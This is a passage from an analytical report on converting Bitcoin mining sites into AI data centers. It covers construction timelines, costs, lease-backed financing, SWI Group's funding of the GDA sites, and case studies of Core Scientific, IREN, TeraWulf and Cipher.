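An owner can put AI equipment in the old mining buildings or construct new ones next to them. Retrofitting saves the cost of a new building shell and may need fewer permits. It works best if the building is sturdy and the tenant's equipment isn't too dense. Riot chose retrofitting for its small first lease to AMD.

Core Scientific has used both conversion and new construction. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) describes the Denton project as converting mining buildings into data centers and adding a new office building, with 478,685 square feet in all. The company also converted its mine at Marble, but it chose new construction at Muskogee, Oklahoma, and Dalton, Georgia. In a new building, engineers can plan the floors, pipes and cable routes around the racks and leave room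 for denser equipment, such as the racks using more than 500 kW that, according to Smolaks, NVIDIA intends to ship by the end of 2027.

Building new also lets the mine keep operating during construction. Applied Digital kept more than 100 MW of mining running while it built its AI campus. But unless the site has spare power, the owner has to shut down the mine in stages as the new halls open. At a PUE of 1.3, each 20 MW of AI computing takes 26 MW of grid power.

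At the hashprice of early December 2026, few owners would gain much by keeping the mine running, but doing so can still make sense if their power contract requires them to pay for a minimum amount. Core Scientific says it will mine during conversions only to meet such commitments and to honor a few contracts with mining customers.

SWI will probably need new buildings for most of its plan. GDA's plans to expand Pyote and Rowdy would nearly triple the two mines' 2025 capacity, and the existing halls could not hold that much extra equipment even after a retrofit.

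### From design to handover

Data center construction typically takes 18 to 36 months, according to Song and colleagues. The table gives rough planning estimates for converting a 100 MW mine that already has its power:

| Stage | Usual duration | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design and permits | 3 to 6 months | Survey the site, agree the tenant's requirements, apply for permits |
| Equipment orders | 12 to 24 months, sometimes longer | Reserve transformers, switchgear, generators and cooling units |
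| Demolition | 1 to 3 months | Remove mining machines, shelves, fans and old wiring |
| Construction | 9 to 18 months | Build or strengthen the halls, then install power, pipes and fiber |
| Testing | 2 to 3 months per hall | Run every system at full load and simulate failures |
| Handover | 1 to 2 weeks per hall | Fix remaining defects and obtain the tenant's acceptance |

The stages overlap. Owners order equipment before the design is finished, and they can keep mining until demolition starts. They usually open one hall at a time, so the first can earn rent while builders finish the last. Epoch AI dates the start of construction at Denton to November 2024. The first 8 MW began running seven months later, and the full 262 MW took 20 months. Fitting out one more hall in an existing shell there should take nine months.

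Equipment and labor can delay a project even if the site has plenty of power. Core Scientific's chief executive, Adam Sullivan, told investors that the supply of experienced contractors and slow-to-arrive equipment was often a bigger constraint than electricity. The company's five projects for CoreWeave employed an average of 3,300 workers on site. To save time, it now orders equipment and starts building before it has a tenant. By March 2026 it had hired a contractor and secured the main equipment to convert a mine at Pecos, Texas, and it expected to finish within 12 months. Building early lets a tenant move in sooner, but the owner may end up with a building that doesn't suit the tenant's chips.

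Core Scientific says it can generally start charging rent within 90 days of power reaching a hall. During that time, engineers test the hall with load banks, which are large electric heaters that imitate the computers. They test individual machines first and finish by cutting the utility supply to see whether everything works together.

Common electrical faults include generators that fail to start or to share the load, batteries that take over too late, and wrongly set circuit breakers that cut off a healthy circuit. In the cooling system, couplings leak, air gets trapped and pumps don't switch over when one fails. Debris left in the pipes can be especially harmful because it blocks the narrow channels in the plates that cool the chips. Builders flush the pipes repeatedly and check the water quality before they connect the racks. Dirty or wrongly connected optical fibers are also common,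 and one slow link can hold up a training job on thousands of GPUs.

Some problems appear only after the computers are installed. Meta found that 13% of its main switchboards had less than 50 kW to spare, while more than half had at least 160 kW. The fullest switchboards limited how much power every GPU in a large job could use. Its engineers also found that the meters in the racks' power supplies read too high. After correcting for this, they raised the limit from 960 W to 1,020 W per GPU, which improved performance by 2–3% without any new equipment.

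## What conversion costs and who pays

Turning a mine into an AI data center costs about $11 million per megawatt of critical IT load, and the chips to fill it cost about two and a half times that. For all the Genesis sites, the buildings alone would cost $10 billion to $12 billion. SWI Group doesn't have that much money, so lenders would have to provide most of it, and they usually want a signed lease first.

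### The building

CleanSpark's estimate of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt is a reasonable starting point. Electrical equipment is usually the largest cost, ahead of the cooling system and the building. A mine's owner already has a grid connection and often a substation, but these are normally a small part of the total cost. Converting a mine rather than building on a new site therefore saves much more time than money. At December 2026 hashprices, selling the old mining machines would offset little of the cost.

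SWI's plans in Europe suggest a similar cost. When it named AiOnX in June 2025, it expected to spend more than €20 billion on 2 GW, or over €10 million (about $11.6 million) per megawatt. If the 2 GW refers to grid power, the cost per megawatt of computing would be about $15 million at a PUE of 1.3. But most of the European projects start from bare land, so they need some equipment that a cryptomining site already has.

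If the owner borrows $11 million per MW at 7% and spends it evenly over 18 months of construction, interest adds about $0.6 million per MW to the cost before any rent comes in.

### Chips and network

IREN agreed to pay Dell $5.8 billion for the GPUs and related equipment at its 200 MW Childress data centers, or $29 million per MW. Epoch AI's estimate for Denton is $9.9 billion for 262 MW, or $38 million per MW, which must include the computers. Subtracting $11 million per MW for the building leaves $27 million per MW. This is close to IREN's figure, which is encouraging because one comes from a purchase contract and the other from an outside estimate.

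At Denton's density of about 385 GPUs per MW, $27 million per MW is roughly $70,000 per GPU, including each GPU's share of the network, storage and other computer parts.

A company that builds the data center and fills it with chips should therefore expect to spend $37 million to $41 million per MW. It will also have to buy chips again long before the building wears out. If each set lasted five years, the four sets needed over 20 years would cost more than $100 million per MW at today's prices, about ten times as much as the building.

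Under an ordinary lease, the tenant spends more than twice as much on chips as the landlord spends on the building. This gives the tenant a good reason to stay, because moving thousands of liquid-cooled GPUs is expensive and they generate no revenue during the move.

### The bill for the Genesis sites

In June, SWI Group put GDA's grid connections at 1.3 GW. At a PUE of 1.3, that would supply 1,000 MW of computing. The table applies the costs above to the whole company and to three smaller projects. The last column matters to SWI only if it runs its own cloud.

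| What SWI converts | Grid power (MW) | Critical IT load (MW) | Cost of buildings | First set of chips and network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyote, at its planned 2025 size | 195 | 150 | $1.5–1.8 billion | $4.1–4.4 billion |
| The power GDA's mines were drawing | 645 | 496 | $5.0–6.0 billion | $13.4–14.4 billion |
| The three large Texas sites | 900 | 692 | $6.9–8.3 billion | $18.7–20.1 billion |
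| All of GDA's connections | 1,300 | 1,000 | $10–12 billion | $27–29 billion |

SWI spent the $500 million on Genesis shares, though it was reported in headlines as the cost of conversion. That sum is 4% to 5% of the cost of construction at all the sites, and would pay for 42 to 50 MW of computing.

The full conversion is also the least likely project in the table. The 12 smaller sites would account for $3.1 billion to $3.7 billion of the total, and instead of converting them, SWI could sell them or keep mining there.

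The sites might also support less computing than the table assumes. At Core Scientific's ratio of grid power to leased power, 1,300 MW would supply only 855 MW of computing. The buildings would then cost less, $8.6 billion to $10.3 billion, but SWI would have less capacity to rent out.

SWI could avoid nearly all of these costs by leasing out only land and power, but its promise to build in Texas to the standard of its European data centers would then mean little.

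### Borrowing against a lease

A landlord usually sets up a separate company to own the data center, and that company signs the lease and takes out the loan. The lender gets first claim on the building and the rent. If the project fails, the lender can take over the data center but normally can't pursue the rest of the landlord's business, unless the landlord has given a guarantee.

The lender bases the size of the loan on the rent, which it wants to exceed the loan payments by a comfortable margin. Bankers call the ratio of rent to loan payments the debt service coverage ratio. If rent starts at $1.5 million per MW a year, as it probably does at Beacon Point, and the lender wants a ratio of 1.3, the annual payments can be up to $1.15 million per MW. At 7% interest, that would repay a loan of $10.5 million per MW over a 15-year lease.

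The next table repeats the calculation for less attractive leases. The interest rates and coverage ratios are illustrative, and each loan must be fully repaid by the end of the lease.

| Lease | Annual rent per MW | Interest rate | Coverage ratio | Largest loan per MW | Share of an $11 million building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 years, strong tenant | $1.5 million | 7% | 1.3 | $10.5 million | 95% |
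| 15 years, weaker tenant | $1.5 million | 9% | 1.5 | $8.1 million | 73% |
| 10 years, weaker tenant, low rent | $1.2 million | 9% | 1.5 | $5.1 million | 47% |

The rent in the last row is close to what Ionic Digital charges at Cedarvale. A landlord on those terms would have to cover more than half of the construction cost with its own money, which is another reason to think Ionic's tenant is paying for part of the building.

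Even with a strong tenant, a lender rarely finances 95% of a project. It wants the owner to lose money first if something goes wrong, so it might ask the owner to put in 20% to 30% of the cost as equity, or $2.2 million to $3.3 million per MW. The owner usually has to spend this equity before the lender releases any money.

Borrowing raises an owner's return on a good project. An owner who buys an $11 million building without a loan and collects $1.5 million in rent earns a 14% return in the first year. If the owner instead puts in $2.75 million and borrows the rest at 7% over 15 years, it keeps about $0.59 million after loan payments, or 22% of its investment, before tax and head office costs.

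It also magnifies the effect of cost overruns, which the owner usually has to cover. A 10% overrun on that building would raise the owner's contribution from $2.75 million to $3.85 million, an increase of 40%. On the full Genesis conversion, a 10% overrun would be $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion, more than SWI raised in October.

Lenders look closely at construction because a tenant doesn't start paying until it gets its data halls. They typically want proof of the grid connection, all the main permits, a contractor committed to a price and a completion date, and an engineer of their own to approve each payment. They also check whether the tenant can cancel the lease if the building is late. A lease that the tenant can cancel after a six-month delay is poor security for a project that depends on transformers that take two years to arrive.

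### When a stronger company guarantees the rent

Google has guaranteed rent that Fluidstack, the AI cloud company at River Bend, owes to two other miners. Weiss (2025) reported in *Google backs $3 billion deal with Bitcoin miner* that the Bitcoin miner TeraWulf announced a $3.7 billion lease of a data center in western New York to Fluidstack in August 2025, and that Google guaranteed $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's obligations. The next month, Google guaranteed $1.4 billion for Fluidstack at the miner Cipher's site in Colorado City, Texas, where Cipher expected $3 billion from the first ten years of the lease.

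Google's guarantee covered 49% of the rent in the first deal and 47% in the second. Half is probably enough for the lender, which needs to recover its loan, while the rest of the rent goes toward running costs and the landlord's profit. The guarantee lets the lender treat much of the rent as a debt owed by Google.

The miners, as landlords, paid for this help with their own shares. Google received 8% of TeraWulf's equity in the original deal and 5.4% of Cipher's. In effect, the miners bought a better credit rating for their tenant. This can still be a good deal for a miner that couldn't otherwise borrow the money to build a data center.

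SWI could have to give something similar in return for a guarantee for one of GDA's sites, such as shares in GDA, in the company that owns the site, or in SWI itself. A direct lease to a highly rated hyperscaler, like AiOnX's in Dublin, would avoid the need for a guarantee.

### Building without a lease

Without a lease, a lender has only the land, the grid connection and a half-finished building as security. It may lend a little against them, at a high rate. The owner can also borrow against its other assets, sell new shares, or issue convertible bonds, which investors can later exchange for shares. All of these options put the whole company at risk if no tenant signs a lease.

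An owner who borrowed the full cost of a $1.1 billion building with 100 MW of computing would owe $77 million a year in interest at 7%, even if the building were empty. SWI's total 2025 revenue was €93.9 million, about $109 million, according to Quartr's *SWI Capital Holding (SWICH) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026).

Owners may still pay for some things early, such as deposits on transformers and generators. They can also take out a short-term loan while they finalize a backstop, as Riot did when it borrowed $573 million from Morgan Stanley. At $11 million per MW, Riot's 191 MW project at Rockdale would cost $2.1 billion, so the loan would cover about a quarter of the cost.

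An AI cloud has a second financing problem because chips lose value much faster than buildings. Lenders therefore want their money back within a few years, ideally from a customer that has already committed to pay. Microsoft's advance payment to IREN was $1.94 billion, a third of the price of the chips and related equipment. A cloud that sells computing to many small customers would find it much harder to get such an advance.

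SWI may need both kinds of financing for the AI cloud it announced in August. A small 20 MW cloud would need about $540 million to $580 million of chips and networking, more than SWI paid for its first GDA shares.

### SWI's own means

George said in August that becoming a listed investment group had given SWI "balance-sheet firepower". Its accounts show fast growth on paper but fairly little income. The 2025 figures below come from Quartr, and the June figures come from ABC Bourse, which covered the half-year report (SWI Group, 2026) the day after its publication on 30 September.

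| | End of 2025 | End of June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total assets | €3.3 billion | €4.4 billion |
| Adjusted net asset value | €1.51 billion | €2.3 billion |
| Net profit for the period | €423.7 million (12 months) | €631.6 million (6 months) |

Net asset value is a company's assets minus its debts and other obligations. "Adjusted" means the company has changed the accounting figure to what it considers a better estimate. Adjusted net asset value is a more useful guide to SWI's size than its €4.4 billion of total assets, because much of that total in effect belongs to lenders and outside investors.

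Most of the growth in 2026 was an accounting gain on GDA, which SWI cannot use to pay contractors unless it sells some of the stake or persuades a bank to lend against it. SWI's 2025 profit was more than four times its revenue, so most of that profit probably came from higher valuations too.

SWI has room to borrow. SWI Capital Holding reported a net loan-to-value ratio (debt minus cash, divided by the value of assets) of 15.3% for 2025. If the ratio was the same in June and SWI raised it to 40%, it could borrow roughly another €1.1 billion against its existing assets. But 7% interest on that debt would come to €76 million a year, most of its 2025 revenue. Lenders might also refuse such a high ratio because many of the assets are unfinished data centers that bring in no rent.

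GDA's mines won't fund much of the conversion at current Bitcoin prices. If they still drew 645 MW and used typical machines, they would make about $55 million a year after paying for electricity at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or lose $59 million at 5 cents. That $55 million would pay for about 5 MW of new data center capacity a year.

Selling other assets is more promising. SWI has put some hotel projects and land for mixed-use developments up for sale, and it wants digital infrastructure to make up more than 90% of its total assets by 2027. It is also considering raising money on the American stock market.

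SWI has other commitments too. In August it dropped its plan to buy a majority of Polarise, a German company, but agreed to provide financing to help the founders reorganize it. AiOnX, which has a budget of more than €20 billion, will compete with GDA for the money SWI raises.

### The share issues of March and October

SWI has raised more than €1 billion by issuing shares since it listed in Amsterdam in February. The first €260 million came in March, when it sold new shares at €5.20 each (SWI Group, 2026). George and Aliya Fund Limited, an existing shareholder, each bought half. SWI raised the money partly to buy the GDA shares and partly for general purposes. Even if it spent all of it on GDA, it needed another €171 million to complete the purchase.

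George and Aliya also got a conditional right to take some of their money back after a "special liquidity event" linked to GDA. SWI did not define the term in its announcement, but it usually means a sale or a stock market listing. If SWI sold or listed GDA to raise money for construction, some of the proceeds might go to these two investors.

On 12 October, SWI Group (2026) announced a second, much larger issue of €800 million in new ordinary shares, in several series, to "institutional investors". SWI gave a "final valuation" of €6.1 billion, according to ABC Bourse's *SWI Group lève 800 millions d’euros auprès d’investisseurs institutionnels* (2026). That is €10.92 for each of the 558.4 million shares in existence after the issue, more than twice the March price.

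The average price was probably lower. The Dutch financial regulator's register, AFM's *SWI Capital Holding Limited* (2026), shows 430.6 million shares in February. SWI issued 50 million in March, so if there were no other changes, it issued about 77.8 million in October. The investors would then have paid an average of €10.28 per share. SWI probably sold the first series at a lower price and based its "final valuation" on the last series.

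Either way, the investors paid a high price compared with SWI's own estimate of its assets. If the €6.1 billion includes the new money, they valued the existing business at €5.3 billion, 2.3 times its adjusted net asset value in June. They may expect the Texas sites to be worth far more with tenants. The share price is a weak check on that valuation because few shares trade freely. SWI said the share issue raised its free float to about 20% of its shares. If all the new shares count toward that, it was only about 7% before.

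ABC Bourse's account of the announcement does not include the investors' names, the payment date, or how much SWI would receive in cash. SWI could have issued some of the shares in exchange for assets, such as other GDA shareholders' stakes. But SWI described the proceeds as funds raised for expansion, which suggests that most or all of the €800 million is cash. Selling the shares in several series may mean that the money arrives in stages.

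SWI listed uses for the money including electrical infrastructure, computing equipment, data center development in Europe and the United States, new AI investments, and larger stakes in companies it already partly owns. The list does not set aside any money for the GDA sites. Some of the money may replace cash that SWI spent over the summer to take control of GDA.

Some investors also received options on their shares, and these options depend on "ECM" milestones. ECM normally stands for equity capital markets, so one milestone could be a share sale or listing in the United States. SWI could receive more money if the options let investors buy more shares, or it might have to return some if they let investors sell their shares back.

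### What €800 million could build

The October issue was worth roughly $900 million. SWI could use it to pay outright for data centers with 75 to 90 MW of critical IT load, less than a tenth of what the Genesis sites could hold. But with good leases, it could use the money as equity and borrow the rest:

| Project | Cost of buildings | Owner's share at 20% to 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyote, at its planned 2025 size | $1.5–1.8 billion | $0.3–0.5 billion |
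| The three large Texas sites | $6.9–8.3 billion | $1.4–2.5 billion |
| All of GDA's connections | $10–12 billion | $2.0–3.6 billion |

On these terms, $900 million would support 250 to 450 MW. SWI could convert Pyote and have money left for another project, but it could not fund all three large Texas sites at once, even if it spent nothing in Europe. If it also bought the chips and borrowed the same share of their cost, the money would support only about 70 to 120 MW.

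Signing leases is therefore more urgent than issuing more shares. On 30 September, SWI said it was in advanced talks with hyperscalers and AI developers about long-term contracts potentially worth tens of billions of dollars, but it still had to sign the contracts and obtain financing. At CleanSpark's average rent, SWI would have to lease out about 530 MW for 20 years to reach even $20 billion. Construction on that scale would cost $5.3 billion to $6.4 billion, of which SWI would probably need $1.1 billion to $1.9 billion in equity.

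SWI has only about 70% of the votes in GDA, so the other shareholders could help pay for the conversion. If they refuse, SWI can put in the whole amount and take a larger share of the company in return. It could also bring in a partner for each site. AiOnX already does this in Dublin, where it owns 39.8% of the project.

SWI could also build in stages and use the first data center to help pay for the next. Suppose it built 150 MW at Pyote for $1.65 billion, borrowed three-quarters of the cost, and leased the building at Beacon Point's starting rent. A property investor who wanted a 9% annual return from the rent would pay about $2.5 billion for it. After selling the building and repaying the loan, SWI would have nearly $1.3 billion before tax and fees, three times what it put in and enough equity for another 350 to 650 MW. But if the tenant was financially weak and the buyer wanted 12%, the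 price would fall to about $1.9 billion, leaving SWI about $640 million for the next site.

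## How earlier conversions went

Bitcoin miners that signed large AI customers in 2024 and 2025 are delivering capacity, though some have fallen behind schedule and most still have a lot to build. Core Scientific is furthest along. By November 2026, it was collecting rent on 485 of the 590 MW it had promised CoreWeave. IREN had handed over a quarter of the capacity Microsoft ordered a year earlier. Miners without a large customer have made much less progress.

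The table counts critical IT load. The figure for TeraWulf's capacity in service is an estimate from its rent.

| Miner and site | AI customer | Announced | MW promised | MW in service | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core Scientific, all CoreWeave sites | CoreWeave | March 2024 to February 2025 | 590 | 485 (November 2026) | Last part due in early 2027 |
| Denton, Texas (included above) | CoreWeave | By February 2025 | 260 | 262 (July 2026) | Fell behind in 2025, now complete |
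| IREN, Childress, Texas | Microsoft | November 2025 | 200 | 50 (August 2026) | Completion moved from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027 |
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack | August 2025 | More than 360 | Roughly 135, including another tenant (third quarter of 2026) | Still building |
| Cipher, Barber Lake, Texas | Fluidstack | September 2025 | 168 | Some (third quarter of 2026) | First rent arrived about when Cipher had planned |

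### Core Scientific and CoreWeave

Core Scientific came out of bankruptcy in January 2024. Two months later it agreed to fit out a building in Austin for CoreWeave, and over the next year CoreWeave signed 12-year leases for about 590 MW at several Core Scientific sites. CoreWeave agreed to pay for most of the construction upfront and deduct some of the money from its rent, so Core Scientific could start without borrowing billions of dollars.

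Construction at Denton was slow at first. In Epoch AI's timeline, 8 MW was running in May 2025 and another 40 MW was due by the end of June, but the site had only 67 MW at the end of the year. *CoreWeave's earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue* (Gerut, 2025) reported that CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast that November and blamed a developer that was behind schedule. The Wall Street Journal later traced the problem to Denton, where rain and wind had kept builders from pouring concrete for about 60 days and design changes had caused further delays. Construction then sped up, and capacity reached 131 MW in March 2026 and doubled by July.

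A building gets power well before it brings in rent. In March 2026, Core Scientific said it had energized about 350 MW for CoreWeave, but it billed for only 225 MW in the first quarter, according to its second-quarter results (Core Scientific, 2026). The rest presumably still needed equipment, testing or the customer's acceptance. By mid-July it was billing for 437 MW.

Core Scientific was testing roughly another 100 MW in November, according to *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* (Ehsan, 2026). The second phase at Dalton, Georgia, was due by early 2027. In March, the company had given the same date for the whole contract, so the trouble at Denton does not seem to have delayed the final delivery.

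In July 2025, CoreWeave agreed to buy its landlord, Core Scientific, for about $9 billion in its own shares, according to *CoreWeave’s $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific provides an AI road map* (Weiss, 2025). The purchase would have freed CoreWeave from about $10 billion of future rent. Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down in October, and *Core Scientific reports 3Q25 results* (Structure Research, 2025) listed the acquisition as canceled.

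Core Scientific's shareholders rejected an offer of 0.1235 CoreWeave shares for each of their own, worth about $20 when the companies signed. At the closing prices of 6 November 2026, those CoreWeave shares would have been worth $5.73, while a Core Scientific share cost $11.76. Refusing was therefore the better choice, although Core Scientific's share price had also fallen from a one-year high of $30.46.

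Rent from AI tenants made up 92% of Core Scientific's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18% a year earlier. In the second quarter, its own mining brought in $21.5 million and cost $33.7 million, including depreciation. Its chief executive said in November that the company expected to stop mining by the end of the year.

Core Scientific still depends heavily on CoreWeave, which rents every megawatt that Core Scientific bills for. CoreWeave's shares lost almost half their value in the month to 6 November. AMD will become a second large tenant in 2027. Core Scientific is taking more financial risk on its next round of construction. Its long-term debt rose from $1.1 billion to $4.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so it will owe interest on a much larger sum if construction runs late.

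### IREN's own GPU cloud

IREN pays for the chips as well as the buildings. It broke ground on Horizon 1, the first of four 50 MW units at Childress, in June 2025, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026). Microsoft didn't sign its $9.7 billion contract until five months later. IREN delivered the unit, complete with GPUs, in August 2026. That took 14 months, while the industry benchmark for a 50 MW data center without chips is 18 months.

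According to Briefly's *Live* coverage of IREN's results around the time of the Microsoft deal, Horizon 1 was on schedule for completion in "Q4". It was about eight months late if that meant the calendar year's fourth quarter, or about two if it meant the fourth quarter of IREN's financial year, which ends in June. The longer delay is plausible because IREN set the target before it had agreed on a design with Microsoft.

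The remaining three units are late because Microsoft asked IREN, after the August handover, to rebuild part of the network so that all 200 MW could serve the newest AI models. IREN now expects to finish in January 2027, or by the end of February if suppliers are slow, according to 金融界's account of its November earnings call, *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026). At the time of the call, Horizon 2 was built and in testing, all the GPUs for Horizon 3 had arrived, and those for Horizon 4 were due within weeks.

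Each month of delay on those 150 MW postpones about $120 million of revenue at the contract's average price. Daniel Roberts, IREN's co-chief executive, said the extra equipment would cost almost nothing and that IREN would owe no penalty. The delay will probably be short, since Microsoft asked for the change and most of the hardware is on site. IREN's shares had fallen 17% that day, partly because Reuters reported that Microsoft was looking more closely at projects by IREN and other AI clouds.

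IREN's AI cloud revenue rose from $71 million to $200 million in one quarter, while its mining revenue fell from $67 million to $28 million, according to Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*. In November 2025, IREN hoped to reach 140,000 GPUs and $3.4 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, according to Capital Brief. It later raised the revenue goal to more than $4 billion, but annualized revenue was $1 billion at the end of September 2026.

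IREN reported a gross margin of 86% on its AI cloud, before depreciation, but the company as a whole lost $263 million in the quarter. It spent about $5 billion on construction and equipment, roughly as much as SWI's total assets in June. It planned to spend another $15 billion by mid-2027 and still needed funding for $6 billion of that. Roberts said IREN had trimmed its spending plans because of financial market conditions.

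Customers are now paying a larger share of equipment costs in advance. Microsoft's advance payment covered about a third of the price of the chips and related equipment. By August 2026, new customers were paying 45% to 55% of the cost of their GPUs in advance, according to The Energy Mag. In November, IREN said customers were paying about 90% in advance under its latest five-year contracts. It had also signed new multiyear contracts for its H100s, a GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, at twice the earlier price. These contracts are good evidence that old chips can keep earning money while computing is scarce, but they don't show how much the chips will earn once supply catches up.

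### Landlords with a guaranteed tenant

TeraWulf and Cipher chose to be landlords. Both leased sites to Fluidstack, and Google guaranteed part of the rent.

TeraWulf's first lease, in August 2025, covered more than 200 MW at its Lake Mariner campus in western New York. Within days Fluidstack took another 160 MW, which brought the expected rent to $6.7 billion over ten years. TeraWulf planned to have the first 200 MW running by the end of 2026.

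*What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that TeraWulf's rental income nearly doubled to $63 million in the third quarter of 2026 and made up 83% of revenue. TeraWulf's first Fluidstack lease averages about $1.85 million per MW a year, and at that rate $63 million a quarter would pay for about 136 MW. Core42, an AI company that became a tenant in December 2024, rents some of that capacity. The estimate is an average for the quarter, so TeraWulf may have had more capacity running by the end of September. It would still need to add a lot in the fourth quarter to meet its target for Fluidstack.

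Some analysts have called TeraWulf's unfinished data centers stranded assets, meaning investments that may never earn back their cost. Its chief executive disputed this in October, arguing that critics misunderstood the order in which the company builds (Moadel, 2026, *TeraWulf Jumps 7% as CEO Pushes Back on Stranded Data Center Fears*). The third-quarter rent supports his view of the buildings that are open, but it is little evidence about the unfinished ones, which depend on financing and on Fluidstack still needing them.

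Cipher promised Fluidstack 168 MW at Barber Lake, near Colorado City, Texas, by September 2026. It received its first AI rent in the third quarter, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). Rent can begin with the first hall, so Cipher may not have delivered all 168 MW by then. It went from signing to first rent in about a year, faster than most construction schedules for a new data center.

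### Keel Infrastructure and Hyperscale Data

Bitfarms, a Canadian miner, decided to leave mining altogether. Ben Gagnon, then its chief mining officer, concluded in late 2023 that the company's power was worth more than its Bitcoin. Core Scientific's first deal with CoreWeave showed him who might pay for that power, according to *Meet ‘Captain Keel,’ the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner* (Tully, 2026).

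A fight for control of Bitfarms preceded its conversion. In 2024 the chief executive sued the company while still in the job, the board fired him, and Riot Platforms launched a hostile $930 million takeover bid. Gagnon became chief executive that July and negotiated a truce, under which Riot named a director and a co-founder left the board. In November 2025, Bitfarms announced that it would wind down mining over the next two years. It planned to convert an 18 MW mine in Washington State first and to finish that work in December 2026. The company moved to the United States and became Keel Infrastructure on 1 April 2026.

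More than two years after Gagnon's change of mind, Keel had a new name and a plan, while Core Scientific had hundreds of megawatts in service. Stable long-term leases were still only an expectation for Gagnon in Tully's November 2026 profile. Keel's power may yet prove valuable, but the company's experience shows how long a miner can spend on internal matters before construction begins.

Hyperscale Data is a smaller and more doubtful case. The company owns a data center in Michigan that had about 30 MW of power in 2025, and it has talked of expanding to 340 MW. In September 2026 it stopped mining there to make room for an AI customer, and its shares dropped 17% the same day.

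Hyperscale Data's Bitcoin holdings had fallen about 79% since late July. Bitcoin's price rose in August, so the company had probably sold most of its coins. A miner might sell to fund a conversion or because it is short of cash. In either case, the company gave up its mining income before the AI customer's payments could replace it. Core Scientific and IREN kept some mining machines running while they built, and had far larger contracts to borrow against.

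### Contracted revenue and extensions

The table separates the rent that tenants have agreed to pay from the rent that depends on extension options.

| Lease | Agreed term | Revenue from agreed term | Revenue with all extensions | Part that depends on extensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeraWulf and Fluidstack, first lease | 10 years | $3.7 billion | $8.7 billion | 57% |
| Cipher and Fluidstack, first lease | 10 years | $3.0 billion | $7.0 billion | 57% |
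| CleanSpark, Sandersville | 20 years | $6.6 billion | $11.6 billion | 43% |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point, first lease | 15 years | $9.8 billion | $25.1 billion | 61% |

In three of the four leases, more than half of the larger total is rent that nobody has promised to pay. Optional extensions sometimes become firm commitments. Fluidstack's lease at Barber Lake, for example, now runs for 20 years, and NewsBTC's figure of $9.1 billion apparently reflects the longer term and some additional capacity. Cipher can now borrow against those later years, which it could not do while they were only an option.

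Partnerships can inflate totals in a similar way. Core Scientific said its arrangement with AMD could support up to 2.5 GW, but the leases cover about 530 MW, or 21% of that. Those leases are worth more than $14 billion over 15 years. Subtracting them from the company's total of more than $24 billion leaves about $10 billion for CoreWeave.

Contracted revenue also depends on delivery. IREN had $20.3 billion of signed contracts in November 2026, about a hundred times its AI revenue in the previous quarter. It will collect the rest of the contract money only if it finishes the data centers, installs the chips and keeps them running.

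### Why some projects moved faster

Weather and design changes delayed Denton, a customer that wanted a better network delayed IREN, and a boardroom fight delayed Bitfarms. None of the delays that these companies or the press explained came from a shortage of grid power. Owning a working mine lets a company avoid the wait for grid power, but not most of the other problems that can delay a data center.

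The customer made the biggest difference. CoreWeave was willing to risk contracting with miners when others were not. In July 2025, Brett Knoblauch, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, told Weiss that hyperscalers hadn't made similar deals because they vetted suppliers for longer and may have doubted that miners could build something as complex as an AI data center. Microsoft's contract with IREN and Google's guarantees followed within months. Miners that converted later therefore had a wider choice of customers, and Core Scientific's progress at Denton gave those customers some evidence that a miner could do the work.

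IREN is an exception to the rule that a tenant should come first. It started building Horizon 1 without one, so it could offer Microsoft a project already under construction. It was able to do this because it had cash, other GPU customers and a large site whose power it controlled. A smaller company that did the same could end up with an empty building.

Size also helped. Denton, Childress, Lake Mariner and Barber Lake each have at least 168 MW for a single customer, enough to justify dedicated construction teams and large equipment orders. Hyperscale Data's Michigan site and Keel's first conversion are much smaller.

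Late changes are hard to avoid, even with a good customer, because AI companies' needs can change during construction. Microsoft asked for its new network after IREN had delivered the first unit. An owner can limit the damage by leaving time in the schedule and agreeing in advance who pays for changes the tenant requests.

### What listed companies leave out

The four miners in the first table are all listed on American stock exchanges and had all signed a large AI customer. Their results show what can happen after a miner finds a tenant, but not how many miners look for one without finding it. Private companies rarely have to announce that a plan has failed, and GDA's planned mine in Boden, Sweden, may have failed without an announcement.

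The record is therefore heavily skewed towards success, and a typical mine's chances are probably worse than the table suggests. How much worse is unknown, because nobody has a good count of the mines whose owners tried to attract AI tenants.

Listed companies choose which measures to publish. Core Scientific reported the megawatts it was billing for in both quarters of 2026 but marked the figure for the second quarter of 2025 as not available, though it would have been tiny. Hut 8 (2026) said in its third-quarter results that it had moved contracted projects "toward delivery", which could mean anything from site clearance to final testing. Denton is better documented because Epoch AI checked the company's statements against satellite images and state construction filings.

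Net profit is an especially poor guide to how a conversion went. Core Scientific lost $1.16 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and made $1.18 billion in the third. TeraWulf's third-quarter profit included a gain of about $728 million (EconoTimes, *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales*, 2026). These swings came mostly from warrants, which let their holders buy new shares at a fixed price. When a company's share price falls, the liability it records for its warrants shrinks, and accounting rules count the decrease as income. Core Scientific's third-quarter profit was therefore largely the result of a fall in its share price.

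Rent received is a more reliable measure of conversion, since a tenant has little reason to pay for a hall it can't use. By that measure, Core Scientific's conversion is real and large, with more than $700 million in annualized revenue from CoreWeave. TeraWulf's is also real but at an earlier stage.

### How GDA's starting point compares

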